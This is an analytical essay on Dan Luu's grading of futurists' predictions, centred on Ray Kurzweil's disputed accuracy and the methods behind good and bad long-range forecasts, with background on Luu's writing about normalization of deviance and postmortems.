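# Dan Luu on the track record of futurists and what it means for AI forecasts

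## Dan Luu, his writing on failure, and how he graded futurists

Dan Luu is a hardware and software engineer who writes long essays about computers, companies and how both go wrong. In September 2022 he published *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, which checks old predictions by well-known futurists against what happened. A futurist here is someone known for broad public predictions about technology and society, often decades ahead. Almost all the futurists he checked did badly. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author, has claimed 86% accuracy, but Luu gives him 7%.

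Luu graded the futurists to help him assess forecasts of the problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years. The people making these forecasts want to start on those problems now, but hardly any of them have been predicting for long enough to have a track record. Luu therefore decided to judge their methods by looking at older predictions that had come due, seeing which methods had worked, and checking whether today's forecasters use them. In the essay's appendix, he does this for some AI timeline forecasts, which estimate when AI will reach some very high level of ability, and finds the same faults as in the futurists' methods. Linch (2022), who posted a link to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on September 15, summarized it as evidence against current efforts at long-range prediction, but admitted to not having finished it.

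Luu's professional background affects how far one can trust his grades. In *How I learned to program*, he says he studied computer engineering and mathematics, choosing engineering by coin flip, and worked from 2005 to 2013 at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors. Centaur built its first such chip by following Intel's manual exactly, then found that some existing software relied on behavior that the manual left undefined but Intel's chips consistently showed. After that, the company copied what the chips did, regardless of the manual. In 2013, through what he considers pure luck, Luu became the second engineer on the project that turned into Google's TPU, a machine learning chip. He left in 2014, held a third job from 2015 to 2017, and then went to the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers. He ends the account without advice because, he says, nobody keeps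 records that would separate luck from skill in a programming career.

Luu is just as offhand about his site. He writes in *About The Blog* that it gets millions of hits a month and that, apart from three or four posts, it contains nothing most of his co-workers don't already know.

Luu's years in chip design help him judge predictions about computing, because many futurists rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Luu complains that many of them took it to mean that everything good about computers doubles every 18 months. He says that by the late 1990s, undergraduates were learning in class that both Moore's law and the speed of single processors were heading for trouble. He leaves some predictions about biology unscored because it is outside his field.

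### Normalization of deviance

Before he wrote about futurists, Luu was best known for writing about how organizations get used to things that ought to alarm them. The term for this, normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Wang notes in *The Normalization of Deviance* that NASA's engineers had known about problems with these seals for years and had seen erosion on earlier flights. Vaughan's explanation is that at each review they compared the damage with what the previous review had accepted, so between 1977 and 1986 the standard went from cautious to very risky without anyone deciding that it should.

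Luu's 2015 essay *Normalization of deviance* draws on a paper by John Banja about disasters in healthcare and doesn't mention Vaughan or Challenger. Luu says he had never seen anyone use the term about software. His material is anecdotes from companies he doesn't name. He reports that many San Francisco startups used a tool called @flaky to deal with automated tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. He asked current and former co-workers from three companies what it did, and all of them guessed that it reruns the test several times and reports a failure if any run fails. In practice companies use it to report a pass if any run passes. The company that wrote the tool is effectively a business that stores other people's data.

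Luu also describes a team that went for months without version control, the software that tracks changes to code and lets several people work on it at once. He got the team to adopt it but couldn't get people to check that the program still built before adding their changes, so the build kept breaking several times a day. When he raised the lost time, someone told him it was fine because it affected everyone equally, so his own ranking wouldn't suffer. In his account of his career, Luu describes what looks like the same team and concedes that the project basically succeeded, though he lost a day or two a week working around the mess. The problems probably lasted because a loss of that size, spread across everyone, never causes an obvious failure on any one day.

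Why do people stop noticing? Banja gives seven factors, which Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, lists in full, and Luu works through six of them with examples from computing:

- The rules look stupid and inefficient. A developer at a big cloud company was certain a configuration change was harmless, so he pushed it although it had failed its tests, and then overrode a second rule when the trial deployment began failing too. The configuration was in fact correct. It exposed a bug in the software underneath, and only luck kept the result from being worse.
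- Knowledge is uneven. New hires are horrified, hear that everyone is concerned about it, get used to it, and say the same to the next new hire.
- People break a rule for the customer's good. The second-worst outage Luu can think of began when someone saw a database slowing down and, to spare users, sent the fix to every machine at once instead of in stages.
- People think the rules are for others, and take it as an insult when a growing company restricts their access to data.
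- Workers are afraid to speak up, in nice cultures as much as in mean ones.
- Bad news gets weaker on its way up. Early in his career a senior colleague agreed with Luu that his method made failure less likely, and rejected it because a failure would then be more embarrassing.

Luu's remedies start from his observation that urging people to do better has little effect. Signs telling doctors and nurses to wash their hands save some lives, but having people stand at the basins and insist on it saves more. The software equivalent is to enforce a practice in code review, where a colleague has to approve each change. His next remedy is to change incentives. At one large company, whoever gave the order to reward dull maintenance work better also read the survey data and spot-checked promotions. Maintenance was never rewarded quite as well as shiny new projects, but the gap narrowed enough that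 doing it no longer wrecked a career. At another company, management issued pronouncements and made people watch a video and take a quiz, but promotions kept going to those who shipped new features. The last remedy is to watch for weak signals, especially the shock of newcomers, who have stopped being shocked by the time they know whom to tell. Luu admits he has no general recipe for picking out the weak signals that matter.

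The essay relies on accounts from Luu, who was well placed to see these problems, and his friends, so it can't show how common the problems are. Programmers still recognized them. Schneier, who writes on computer security, pointed his readers to the essay, and the podcast Ruby Rogues invited Luu on to discuss it.

### Postmortems

A postmortem is a written account of a system failure, its causes and its lessons. Luu read many of them at Google and Microsoft and wrote an essay on what they have in common. The essay was circulating by September 4, 2015, when Tsai (2015) quoted from it in *Lessons Learned From Reading Postmortems*. It has somewhat firmer evidence than the essay on deviance, though Luu says in *Reading postmortems* that he has done no formal analysis.

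Configuration changes, which alter a system's settings rather than its code, are the most common cause of really bad outages that Luu has seen. When he searched for public postmortems of global outages, about half listed a configuration change as the cause. He warns that published postmortems aren't a representative sample, but he found configuration over-represented in other collections too. Companies test new code and release it gradually, but they send new settings everywhere at once.

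Luu relies on a study by Ding Yuan and colleagues for his view of error handling, the code that runs when something else has already failed. They looked at a couple of hundred bugs in five widely used data systems and picked out 48 critical failures, the sort that can take down a whole cluster of machines or corrupt data. In 92% of those, the system had handled an error wrongly. A quarter came from ignoring the error, and another 23% came from mistakes that any test running the error-handling code would have caught. The probabilities of separate failures therefore can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because one fault triggers code that nobody has properly tested, and that code often has a fault of its own.

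Hardware fails more often than its makers advertise. One study Luu cites found memory errors at over ten times the stated rate. When people make mistakes, Luu would rather blame the process than the person, since anyone repeatedly put in a situation where a mistake causes a catastrophe will eventually make one. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray attributed 42% of failures to operators, configuration and maintenance combined.

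One of his observations bears directly on the futurists. He found that human error was a more common cause in internal postmortems at Google and Microsoft than in public ones, even though the two companies automate more than most. He guesses that companies are less willing to publish a postmortem when the cause was somebody carrying out a risky manual procedure. If so, anyone who learns about failure from what organizations choose to publish gets a flattering picture.

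He also keeps a public list of short entries about failures, *A List of Post-mortems!*, on the code-hosting site GitHub under the account name danluu. It is sorted under headings such as configuration errors, hardware and power, time, and databases. In one entry, Google added a lone slash to its list of dangerous addresses, and every site on the web came up with a warning. In another, a backup generator at Amazon failed in a storm although it had passed a load test two months earlier and a power-on test every week. The entries run to at least November 2025, when a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, produced a file too large for its software and caused a systemwide outage.

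### Whom he graded

Futurists seldom write postmortems, which Luu puts first among their faults. He says they make hundreds of predictions, count the ones that came true, and offer the result as a reason to believe the next batch. When a reader caught a mistake in Luu's own essay, he published a correction and discussed it in the terms of a company postmortem. To get around futurists' self-selection, he took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing them himself.

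Luu dropped six futurists from his list. The only predictions he could find from the artist Laurie Anderson were song lyrics that some people read as foretelling the September 11 attacks. Stephen Hawking's predictions were too far in the future to grade and were closer to advice. Luu couldn't easily find any predictions in English by Thorkil Kristensen. John Zerzan advocated social change more than he predicted it, and Arthur Harkins and David Sears weren't notable enough. That left eight: Kurzweil, Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller, Michio Kaku, John Naisbitt, Gerard O'Neill, Patrick Dixon and Alvin Toffler.

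Luu planned to compare the methods of futurists who predicted well with the methods of those who predicted badly. All eight did badly, so he added some better predictors from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s. He acknowledges that choosing them this way brings in "quite a few potential biases". He remembered them because they had been right, so their success can't count as a finding, and the most readers can learn from them is how they made their predictions. He partly offset this by reading no other evaluations of prediction methods until he had written 98% of the essay. He then found that he mostly agreed with *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which used completely different data.

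### The grading rules

Luu's main rule is to grade predictions as written, so a prediction counts as correct only if everything it says came true by its date. Dixon predicted in 1998 that telephone menus would switch from push buttons to voice recognition by 2002, and that recognition would be practically perfect by 2005. Voice recognition menus were commonplace by 2022, but Luu marks the prediction wrong. Graders call this a near miss, meaning a prediction that was partly right, or right but late. Some graders set near misses aside, but Luu counts them as wrong on the grounds that a near miss is still a miss. The rule can also help the futurist. Dixon said digital cameras would rival film by 2020. This happened so much earlier that he had plainly misjudged the pace, but Luu marks the prediction correct because it is true as written.

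Luu counts a prediction that joins several things with "and" as correct only if all of them hold. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use personal computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu marks this wrong because people had only the book-sized ones.

Luu doesn't count statements that something "may" happen as right or wrong, because nothing could show them false. For example, Kaku wrote in 1997 that by 2020 it may be possible for anyone on earth to have their DNA code stored on a CD. Luu leaves this sentence out because it would be correct whether or not anyone ever did so.

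Luu gives no score to authors who are vague throughout, such as Naisbitt and Toffler. Naisbitt's *Megatrends* says that new information technologies will at first take over old industrial tasks and then gradually give rise to new activities and products. Luu thinks this is false as a general claim but can see how someone would defend it, and most of the book is similarly vague. Fresco and O'Neill wrote mainly about dates still to come, and Luu found too few predictions by Fuller to rate. Only three of the eight futurists, Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, have a percentage that Luu treats as a real score.

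### Where the design is weak

Luu graded alone and knew whose predictions he was grading, and in places this shows. He left three of Kurzweil's predictions unscored because the accuracy was already so low that he didn't care to look them up. He also didn't always follow his own rule strictly. Kaku predicted that in 2020 people would speak to their appliances and the appliances would answer. Luu graded this "no" because Kaku implied it would be everywhere, although Kaku's words alone don't say so and plenty of people had a talking speaker in the kitchen by 2020. He had graded Dixon's prediction about cameras by its literal wording instead. The LessWrong post *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* recommends the essay and remarks that Luu evaluates track records "pretty differently" from how the post's writer would.

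Individual scoring decisions like these don't change the totals much. Luu didn't score Dixon's correct prediction that the big television companies would lose viewers, because it was already happening. Counting it would have raised Dixon's score from 8 out of 79 to 9 out of 80, or from 10% to 11%. The choice of scoring rule can make a bigger difference. Luu estimates that Yegge scores about 50% if his predictions are graded as written, and between seven and eight out of nine if getting the direction right is enough.

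He also read only parts of several books, and he took Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia and Fuller's from one interview. For Dixon, he graded the introduction and the first main chapter and skimmed the rest. He gave up on Toffler after about nine chapters and on Kaku's *Visions* somewhere in the middle, having started at the beginning to avoid cherry-picking. Kaku scored 3%, which would rise to 6% if one half-credit prediction got full credit. This implies that he earned half a mark out of roughly 17. Luu adds that the rate would probably be low even if the rest of the book were full of correct predictions, but if the unread half held as many predictions and all of them were right, Kaku would score about 50%. Nothing in the first half makes that likely, but Luu's claim is still a guess about pages he hadn't read.

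The scores also measure how often a futurist was right, but they don't measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, things he calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Toffler asks his readers to put a silent "probably" in front of every "will". Dixon says his expectations range from the inevitable to the less probable but still worth preparing for. A forecaster who lists a hundred long shots, labels them as such and sees ten come true may have judged the odds perfectly, but grading his predictions as written gives him 10%. Dixon could have avoided this problem by giving each prediction a probability. Because he didn't, nobody can now tell whether he was badly calibrated or knowingly made unlikely predictions.

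The biggest problem for comparisons between people is the lack of a baseline. Luu didn't ask what a sensible non-futurist would have scored on the same questions, and he says he didn't separate wild predictions from boring ones. Yegge was writing in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own industry, while Dixon was writing in 1998 about schools, surgery, tax and North Korea. Luu responds that the futurists' short-range predictions also came nowhere near 50% accuracy, but he doesn't score those separately.

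## Ray Kurzweil: 86% by his own count, 7% by Luu's

The 86% comes from Kurzweil's own report, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), in which he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%. By "essentially correct" he meant that something hadn't happened by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He thought this was fair because the book gave its predictions by decade, not by year.

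Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later repeated the 86% in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the version of the list from when the article appeared and counted 4 correct out of 59, or 7%. If he includes a few more items that he had left out but thinks one could argue for, the score is 7 out of 62, or 11%.

The two men therefore graded different sets of predictions. Luu's list covers dates from 1985 to 2019, and much of it concerns 2019, for which Kurzweil was looking 20 years ahead instead of ten. The list leaves out Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997, and his predictions about life expectancy, which failed badly. Luu accepts that a full survey would change the percentage somewhat but finds it extremely implausible that the figure would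 reach 86%.

Some predictions for 2009 are in both sets, though not always in the same words:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Wrong |
| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | Wrong |
| Interest is growing in neural nets, genetic algorithms and similar methods | Correct | Wrong |
| Computers range in size from rings and pins to books | Essentially correct | Wrong |
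| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | Correct | Not scored |

Kurzweil graded himself very generously. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, citing evidence that included jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He did the same for his prediction that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, while conceding that most American wireless carriers didn't yet offer mobile video calls. He also raised his score by splitting sentences. In one sentence, he predicted that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. He counted this as two predictions and marked the first partially correct and the second correct. It would be a single miss if graded as written.

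Luu, though, is sometimes stricter than his own rule, as he was with Kaku's talking appliances. He marked Kurzweil's prediction about disappearing cables wrong because even in 2022 they hadn't come close to disappearing. But, as Kurzweil points out, cables can be disappearing while there are still plenty of them. Luu also rejected the prediction about eyeglass displays because pilots already had head-mounted ones in 1999, so he didn't think such limited use could count as success. In both cases, he graded a sensible guess at what Kurzweil had in mind instead of the prediction as written.

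The rule also gave Kurzweil full credit for predicting cochlear implants and none for predicting neural nets, which were much harder to foresee. He expected massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms to be in wide use by 2019. By then neural nets were running speech recognition, translation and photo search for a large part of the world. But genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by repeated mutation and selection, were still a minor technique, and Luu marked the prediction wrong because it required both to be in wide use. Kurzweil also expected wide use of cochlear implants, electronic devices that restore some hearing. Luu counts this as a hit but calls it boring, since it was arguably true in 1999 and the number of implants kept growing slowly.

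### Drawing the curve first

Luu is more interested in how Kurzweil arrived at his predictions. Kurzweil's central idea, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that progress keeps speeding up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He expects computing to show double exponential growth, meaning that the time it takes to double keeps getting shorter. The usual objection is that no exponential growth lasts. Kurzweil replies that each technology does level off, but engineers then find another to continue the trend, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

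Luu's best example of what goes wrong is Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people were "adding almost a half a year every year" to the human life span and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. After that, a person's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged.

Luu checked the starting figure. Life expectancy in the US was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was 0.3, but much of that came from poorer countries catching up as they reduced early deaths, which says little about how long people can live at the top end. Luu finds three kinds of rounding up here:

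- Kurzweil picked the most favorable figure.
- He then rounded that figure up to a half.
- He didn't plot the whole series, although he says he likes to work from growth curves. Since about 1950 the line has been roughly straight, and if anything it has been flattening.

The rounding matters a great deal to the forecast. For the rate of gain to reach a full year within a decade, it only has to double from half a year, but it has to rise fivefold from the American figure and tenfold from the figure for the longest-lived groups. If it stays level at any of these rates, it never reaches a full year.

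By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date, 18 years later than he had predicted in 2001. He also changed his account of the past. In 2001 he had called the growth of the life span one of his exponential trends. In his 2010 report he kept the forecast but wrote that medical progress had so far been linear, because it depended on accidental discoveries, and that it would turn exponential now that medicine had become an information technology.

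Luu finds the same habit in Kurzweil's chart of computer performance. The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth makes a straight line and anything faster curves upward. According to Luu, Kurzweil plotted points from the era of silicon chips and one much older point from before silicon, when a different trend applied, then fitted what looks like a cubic curve to them all. The old point pulls the left end of the curve far down, which makes a cubic rise steeply on the right. Kurzweil took this rise as evidence that growth was accelerating, but it came largely from the one old point and the choice of curve.

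The silicon points did bend upward a little. Luu was following the industry's published roadmaps at the time and remembers why. The roadmaps set a pace for shrinking transistors, and for a few years chip companies raced to beat it and succeeded. Engineers expected both this faster pace and Dennard scaling to end. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, which had let designers make chips faster without overheating them. Any engineer would have told Kurzweil this, but he was looking at the shape of the curve and not at what produced it.

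That criticism is right about double exponential growth, but it doesn't refute all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing. His forecast of a trillion calculations a second for $1,000 came true in 2009, thanks to graphics cards. Luu concedes that it is "technically true" but leaves it unscored because he thinks peak speed is a silly way to measure a computer. He may be right, but peak speed is also the kind of quantity that Kurzweil's method should predict best.

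### Asking volunteers instead

A better check on the 86% came from volunteers who graded the same book for the same year. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, broke the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked readers of the forum LessWrong and of a futurology group on Reddit to give each one a number from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the statement was true and a 5 that it was false, while 2 and 4 stood for weakly true and weakly false, and 3 was for raters who couldn't make up their minds. A second *Assessing Kurzweil* post gives the details. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted a total of 531 ratings. Armstrong told them to judge the world as of 2011, which gave Kurzweil's predictions two extra years to come true.

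Of these ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, working through the site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The grace period should have made most of the predictions Kurzweil called essentially correct count as true, but both groups' totals were still half his figure or less. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

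Some of the 42% came from easy predictions, such as that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Kurzweil had paired this with a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel. One rater marked the prediction about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked people to judge the predictions against the world before COVID-19, so Kurzweil got no credit for the sudden switch to remote classes and meetings. This time 34 people supplied 3,078 ratings, and Kurzweil did much worse. About 12% of the ratings were "true", another 12% were "weakly true", and half were a plain "false". The raters were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a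 distance, and they rated all five false.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used both assessments when he argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that futurists' records are good enough for people to take AI forecasts seriously. He noted that about as many predictions were rated true as false for 2009, but that false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. He rated Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", because the predictions were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

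Luu thinks Karnofsky overstates Kurzweil's accuracy. He argues that "weakly true" should count as false if one reads predictions as written. He also objects to pooling the ratings for all the statements, because this gives the percentage of ratings that were "true", not the percentage of predictions. If ten people rate ten predictions, and each prediction gets one "true" and nine "false" ratings, pooling gives 10% true even though a majority rejected each prediction. Luu adds that raters could skip any statement, so some statements carry more weight in the total than others.

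Luu is right that the pooled figure doesn't give the share of predictions that came true. But skipping affected the results much less than he suggests. For 2019, 24 of the 34 raters went through all 105 statements, and they supplied over 80% of the ratings. Only four raters left gaps instead of working down the list in order, and excluding them changed nothing to two significant figures. For 2009, Luu has some of the facts wrong. He writes of eight raters and 506 ratings, picked arbitrarily, and thinks Armstrong rated every statement himself. In fact, a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172. Each volunteer had a list in random order, and together they departed from that order three times. Stopping partway down a random list makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. The noise is a fair complaint, since there are only about three ratings per statement.

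If pooling is out, one has to decide statement by statement, and the answer depends on the rule. For the 105 statements about 2019:

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating under 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Mean rating under 2 | 8 | 8% |
| "True" is the most common rating | 14 | 13% |

Luu uses the first rule, which gives the lowest figure. It requires near-unanimity, because a few "false" answers pull the mean up far. For the statement about cochlear implants, more raters chose "true" than any other answer, but the mean was about 2.5 because many others gave it a 4 or a 5. The raters probably had different ideas of what "widely used" meant. The rule also makes it hard for a statement to count as false, which helps Kurzweil. Only 32 statements (30%) have a mean of 4.5 or more, although half of all the ratings were "false".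 The other 70 statements are neither true nor false by this rule.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 do badly under all of these rules, and Luu's own 7% falls in the middle of the range. Karnofsky's "fine" is hard to defend for 2019, while "mediocre" seems about right for 2009 if partly true predictions get credit. Luu also objects that LessWrong readers are poor judges because the site's members upvote plainly wrong comments. His only example is a comment about why cars don't have six doors, which is weak evidence about 34 other people.

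### Late or wrong

All of these graders held predictions to their deadlines, and Kurzweil's defenders think this misses what was good about him. Someone who predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010 was wrong if it happened in 2011, but not in the same way as someone whose prediction for 1965 never came true. A person whose bold predictions all come true ten years late has still seen something that most people missed.

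Kurzweil makes this argument himself. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on it, to go to a foundation of the winner's choice. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins the bet. Kurzweil says his own vision would still be essentially correct, because Kapor thinks a pass is centuries away if it happens at all.

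When computing speed grows quickly enough, a forecast can be nearly twenty times too high but only three years early. Kurzweil expected the top supercomputers of 2009 to do 20 quadrillion calculations a second. One of the leading machines did a little over one quadrillion, and a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a machine as fast as he had predicted and would have it running in 2012.

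Luu accepts that bold predictions can be useful even when they all fail, but he doesn't think this helps Kurzweil, whose correct predictions weren't the bold ones. Besides the cochlear implants, they include the prediction that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse. Luu imagines one person who makes 40 boring bets and wins 7, and another who makes the same 40 bets with the same 7 wins, plus 22 wild bets that all lose. He argues that the second person shouldn't get extra credit for the wild bets. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to excuse a score of 7%, but it doesn't settle whether Kurzweil's wild predictions were simply wrong or would come true later than he said, which nobody could know in 2022.

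Four years later, some of these predictions seem to have come true late. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong and said that even in 2022 the translations were "comically bad". By 2026 an ordinary phone can translate a spoken conversation well enough for most purposes. Kurzweil expected computers to start making their own work in all the arts, including music, by 2019. Luu was right that this was not even close in spirit for that year, but good image generators reached the public in the summer of 2022, just before he published, and music and video generators followed. Kurzweil also wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have deep relationships with automated personalities, and that some people would want to give these personalities rights, which is a fair description of 2026.

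Driverless cars are a more mixed case. Luu lists them among the things that would have made Kurzweil's 2010 very different from the real one. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in a number of cities, but Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would do most of the driving and people would be forbidden to drive on highways unassisted, which is still far off. He also got the mechanism wrong, since his early version relied on sensors embedded along the roads, while today's driverless cars rely mostly on their own sensors and on software trained on huge amounts of driving data.

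Other predictions still haven't come true. Computers run on silicon, not on the carbon nanotubes he expected by 2019, fully convincing virtual touch hasn't arrived, and people still age and die at about the same ages as before. By 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. This pattern fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to medicine as confidently as to computing. It also fits poorly with Luu's claim that only the safe predictions came true, since translation, machine-made art and artificial companions were not safe bets in 1999.

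None of this changes the 7%, because the deadlines have passed. The deadlines matter by Kurzweil's own standard. He says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his projects to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. An inventor who had timed a translating telephone for 2005 would have gone out of business long before the world was ready.

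Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has three years left. Forecasts of human-level AI made in late 2026 range from the next year or two to around the middle of the century, depending on the forecaster and what they count as human-level, so his date is no longer eccentric, though it is still toward the early end. If a computer passes the test on Kapor's terms by the 2029 deadline, Kurzweil's wild prediction will have come true on time.

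## The other futurists, and the people who predicted better

Kurzweil's 7% is typical of the group. None of the other seven futurists Luu graded did much better, although their methods were quite different:

| Futurist | Luu's result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | 8 of 79 (10%) | Extends current trends and expects a sharp break with "second millennial thinking" |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Expects quantum physics, computing and biotechnology to speed each other up |
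| Buckminster Fuller | 0% on a few items | Free association from the words for things |
| Gerard O'Neill | About 0% on a few items | Bets on whatever earlier futurists underrated |
| Jacque Fresco | Mostly too far ahead to score; none right so far | Works back from the values people will hold |
| John Naisbitt | Too vague to score | Tracks the topics in local newspapers |
| Alvin Toffler | Too vague to score | Extends exponential trends |

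Dixon's total may be slightly too low. Luu's appendix marks at least ten of Dixon's predictions as a yes, not eight, which would give him 13%. Two of the ten were about trends already well under way in 1998, and Luu may have left them out of the count, as he did with Dixon's remark about television audiences. Luu also thinks Dixon and Naisbitt were closer than the others on the general shape of the future, though he notes that vague predictions can much more easily sound roughly right. Open Philanthropy similarly complains that so many old long-range forecasts are imprecise that it is hard to assess their accuracy.

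Kaku thought he had avoided the mistakes of people like Kurzweil, whose predictions he called "preposterous". He had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*, and he believed that physicists were especially good at predicting the future. He then predicted that a microprocessor would cost one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, because he expected Moore's law to continue smoothly until 2020 and then stop. He also thought microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 but fiber optics wouldn't, because lasers are quantum devices, even though transistors also depend on quantum mechanics.

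O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, spent more time than anyone else on the list asking why earlier futurists had failed. He concluded that they had expected too much social change and too little technological change, and had badly underestimated spaceflight. He corrected for these errors by doing the opposite, but his predictions were no better. In 1981 he expected many space colonies to exist by about 2010. When he listed the industries that would decide whether America kept its economic lead over Japan, he included magnetic flight and family aircraft but not software.

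Toffler was either unlucky or careless in his choice of trends. In *Future Shock* (1970), he pointed out that the top speed of human travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards. He invited readers to imagine where this was leading, but for nearly everyone the increase stopped at the speed of an airliner.

### Dixon's phone lines

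A forecaster can get a trend roughly right and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper, and they kept getting cheaper roughly as he expected. But he wrongly concluded that by 2005 most households in rich countries would have several phone numbers and most executives would have far more lines at home than they had at work in 1998.

But the price of a line only determines how many a family can afford, and how many it wants depends on what the lines are for. A second line was useful in the 1990s because a teenager or a modem could tie up the first one for hours. Mobile phones and broadband solved that problem without a second line. Dixon correctly predicted that people would use mobile phones in most of the places where they then used landlines, and according to Luu he expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did. But he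 didn't connect this to his prediction about how many lines families would have.

The grade is debatable. A family with a landline and three mobile phones has several phone numbers, so the sentence about households could count as correct if taken literally. Luu acknowledges this reading but marks the prediction wrong because the context shows that Dixon meant landlines.

Dixon made a related mistake about phone bills. He predicted that phone companies would switch to flat rates because calls would become so cheap that measuring the time and distance of each one would cost too much compared with the calls themselves. Luu gives him credit for predicting flat rates but not for his reasoning. People can only make so many calls a day, and a record of who called whom and for how long takes up little storage. One minute of an ordinary digital phone call is about 480,000 bytes, while a record of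 the call might be a few hundred. Storage would have to become vastly more expensive relative to transmission before the cost of keeping records mattered, and Dixon himself expected storage to keep getting cheaper. Luu's phone bill still lists his calls, although he pays nothing extra for them.

### The errors they shared

Luu ends up with a list of faults that nearly all the futurists had in some combination:

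- They don't learn from their misses, because they count only their hits.
- They have a cocktail party understanding of their subjects, which is Luu's phrase for knowing the buzzwords but not how things work. Dixon was right that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers had to keep rewriting it for new chips. That causes almost none of the bugs.
- They apply one big idea, or a few, to everything.
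- They are far too certain, above all about exponential trends, where a small error in the growth rate becomes a huge error after 20 years. Luu thinks someone in 2000 could have made a reasonable forecast of computers in 2022, but only as a range of outcomes, with a lot of weight on a severe slowdown.
- They fall into panacea thinking, a phrase Luu credits to Waleed Khan, which means assuming that one technology will solve nearly every problem. Many futurists up to the 1970s thought powerful computers would end scarcity. Luu's counterexample is the shortage of construction workers after the 2008 housing crash, which lasted until just before COVID-19 and which no amount of computation would have fixed.
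- They start from assumptions without evidence. Fresco derived the future from the values that people would hold, but he never explained how he knew these values, and they were the same as his own.

Pessimists seem to make the same mistakes, though Luu only took a quick look at them. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and much later he denied ever having made predictions.

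The list is plausible, but all the futurists failed, so their record can't show which of these faults caused the failures or whether people without these faults predict any better. Answering those questions requires looking at the people who predicted well.

### Yegge and the Microsoft memos

Steve Yegge worked at Amazon and then Google. Luu scored nine predictions from one of Yegge's blog posts and found about half of them right as written, and more if getting the direction right is enough. Yegge's largest mistake was to expect languages based on Lisp, an old and much-admired programming language, to take over. He also predicted that web programming would displace most other ways of writing the software people use directly, and that machine learning would become very important to Google.

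Yegge put little effort into the post. By his own account, he read a lot, noticed what people were talking about more often, and started writing with only the first prediction in mind. Dixon and Naisbitt also spotted trends, but Luu thinks the difference is that Yegge knew his industry well enough to tell which ones mattered.

Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, which is so few predictions that his long-run rate could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Even a quarter is above Dixon's 10%, but Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him being right, and the questions were probably easier. Luu replies that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and was often right for the reasons he gave. This would be better evidence than the nine predictions, but Luu only sampled the later ones, and many were on Google's internal network, so nobody else can check them.

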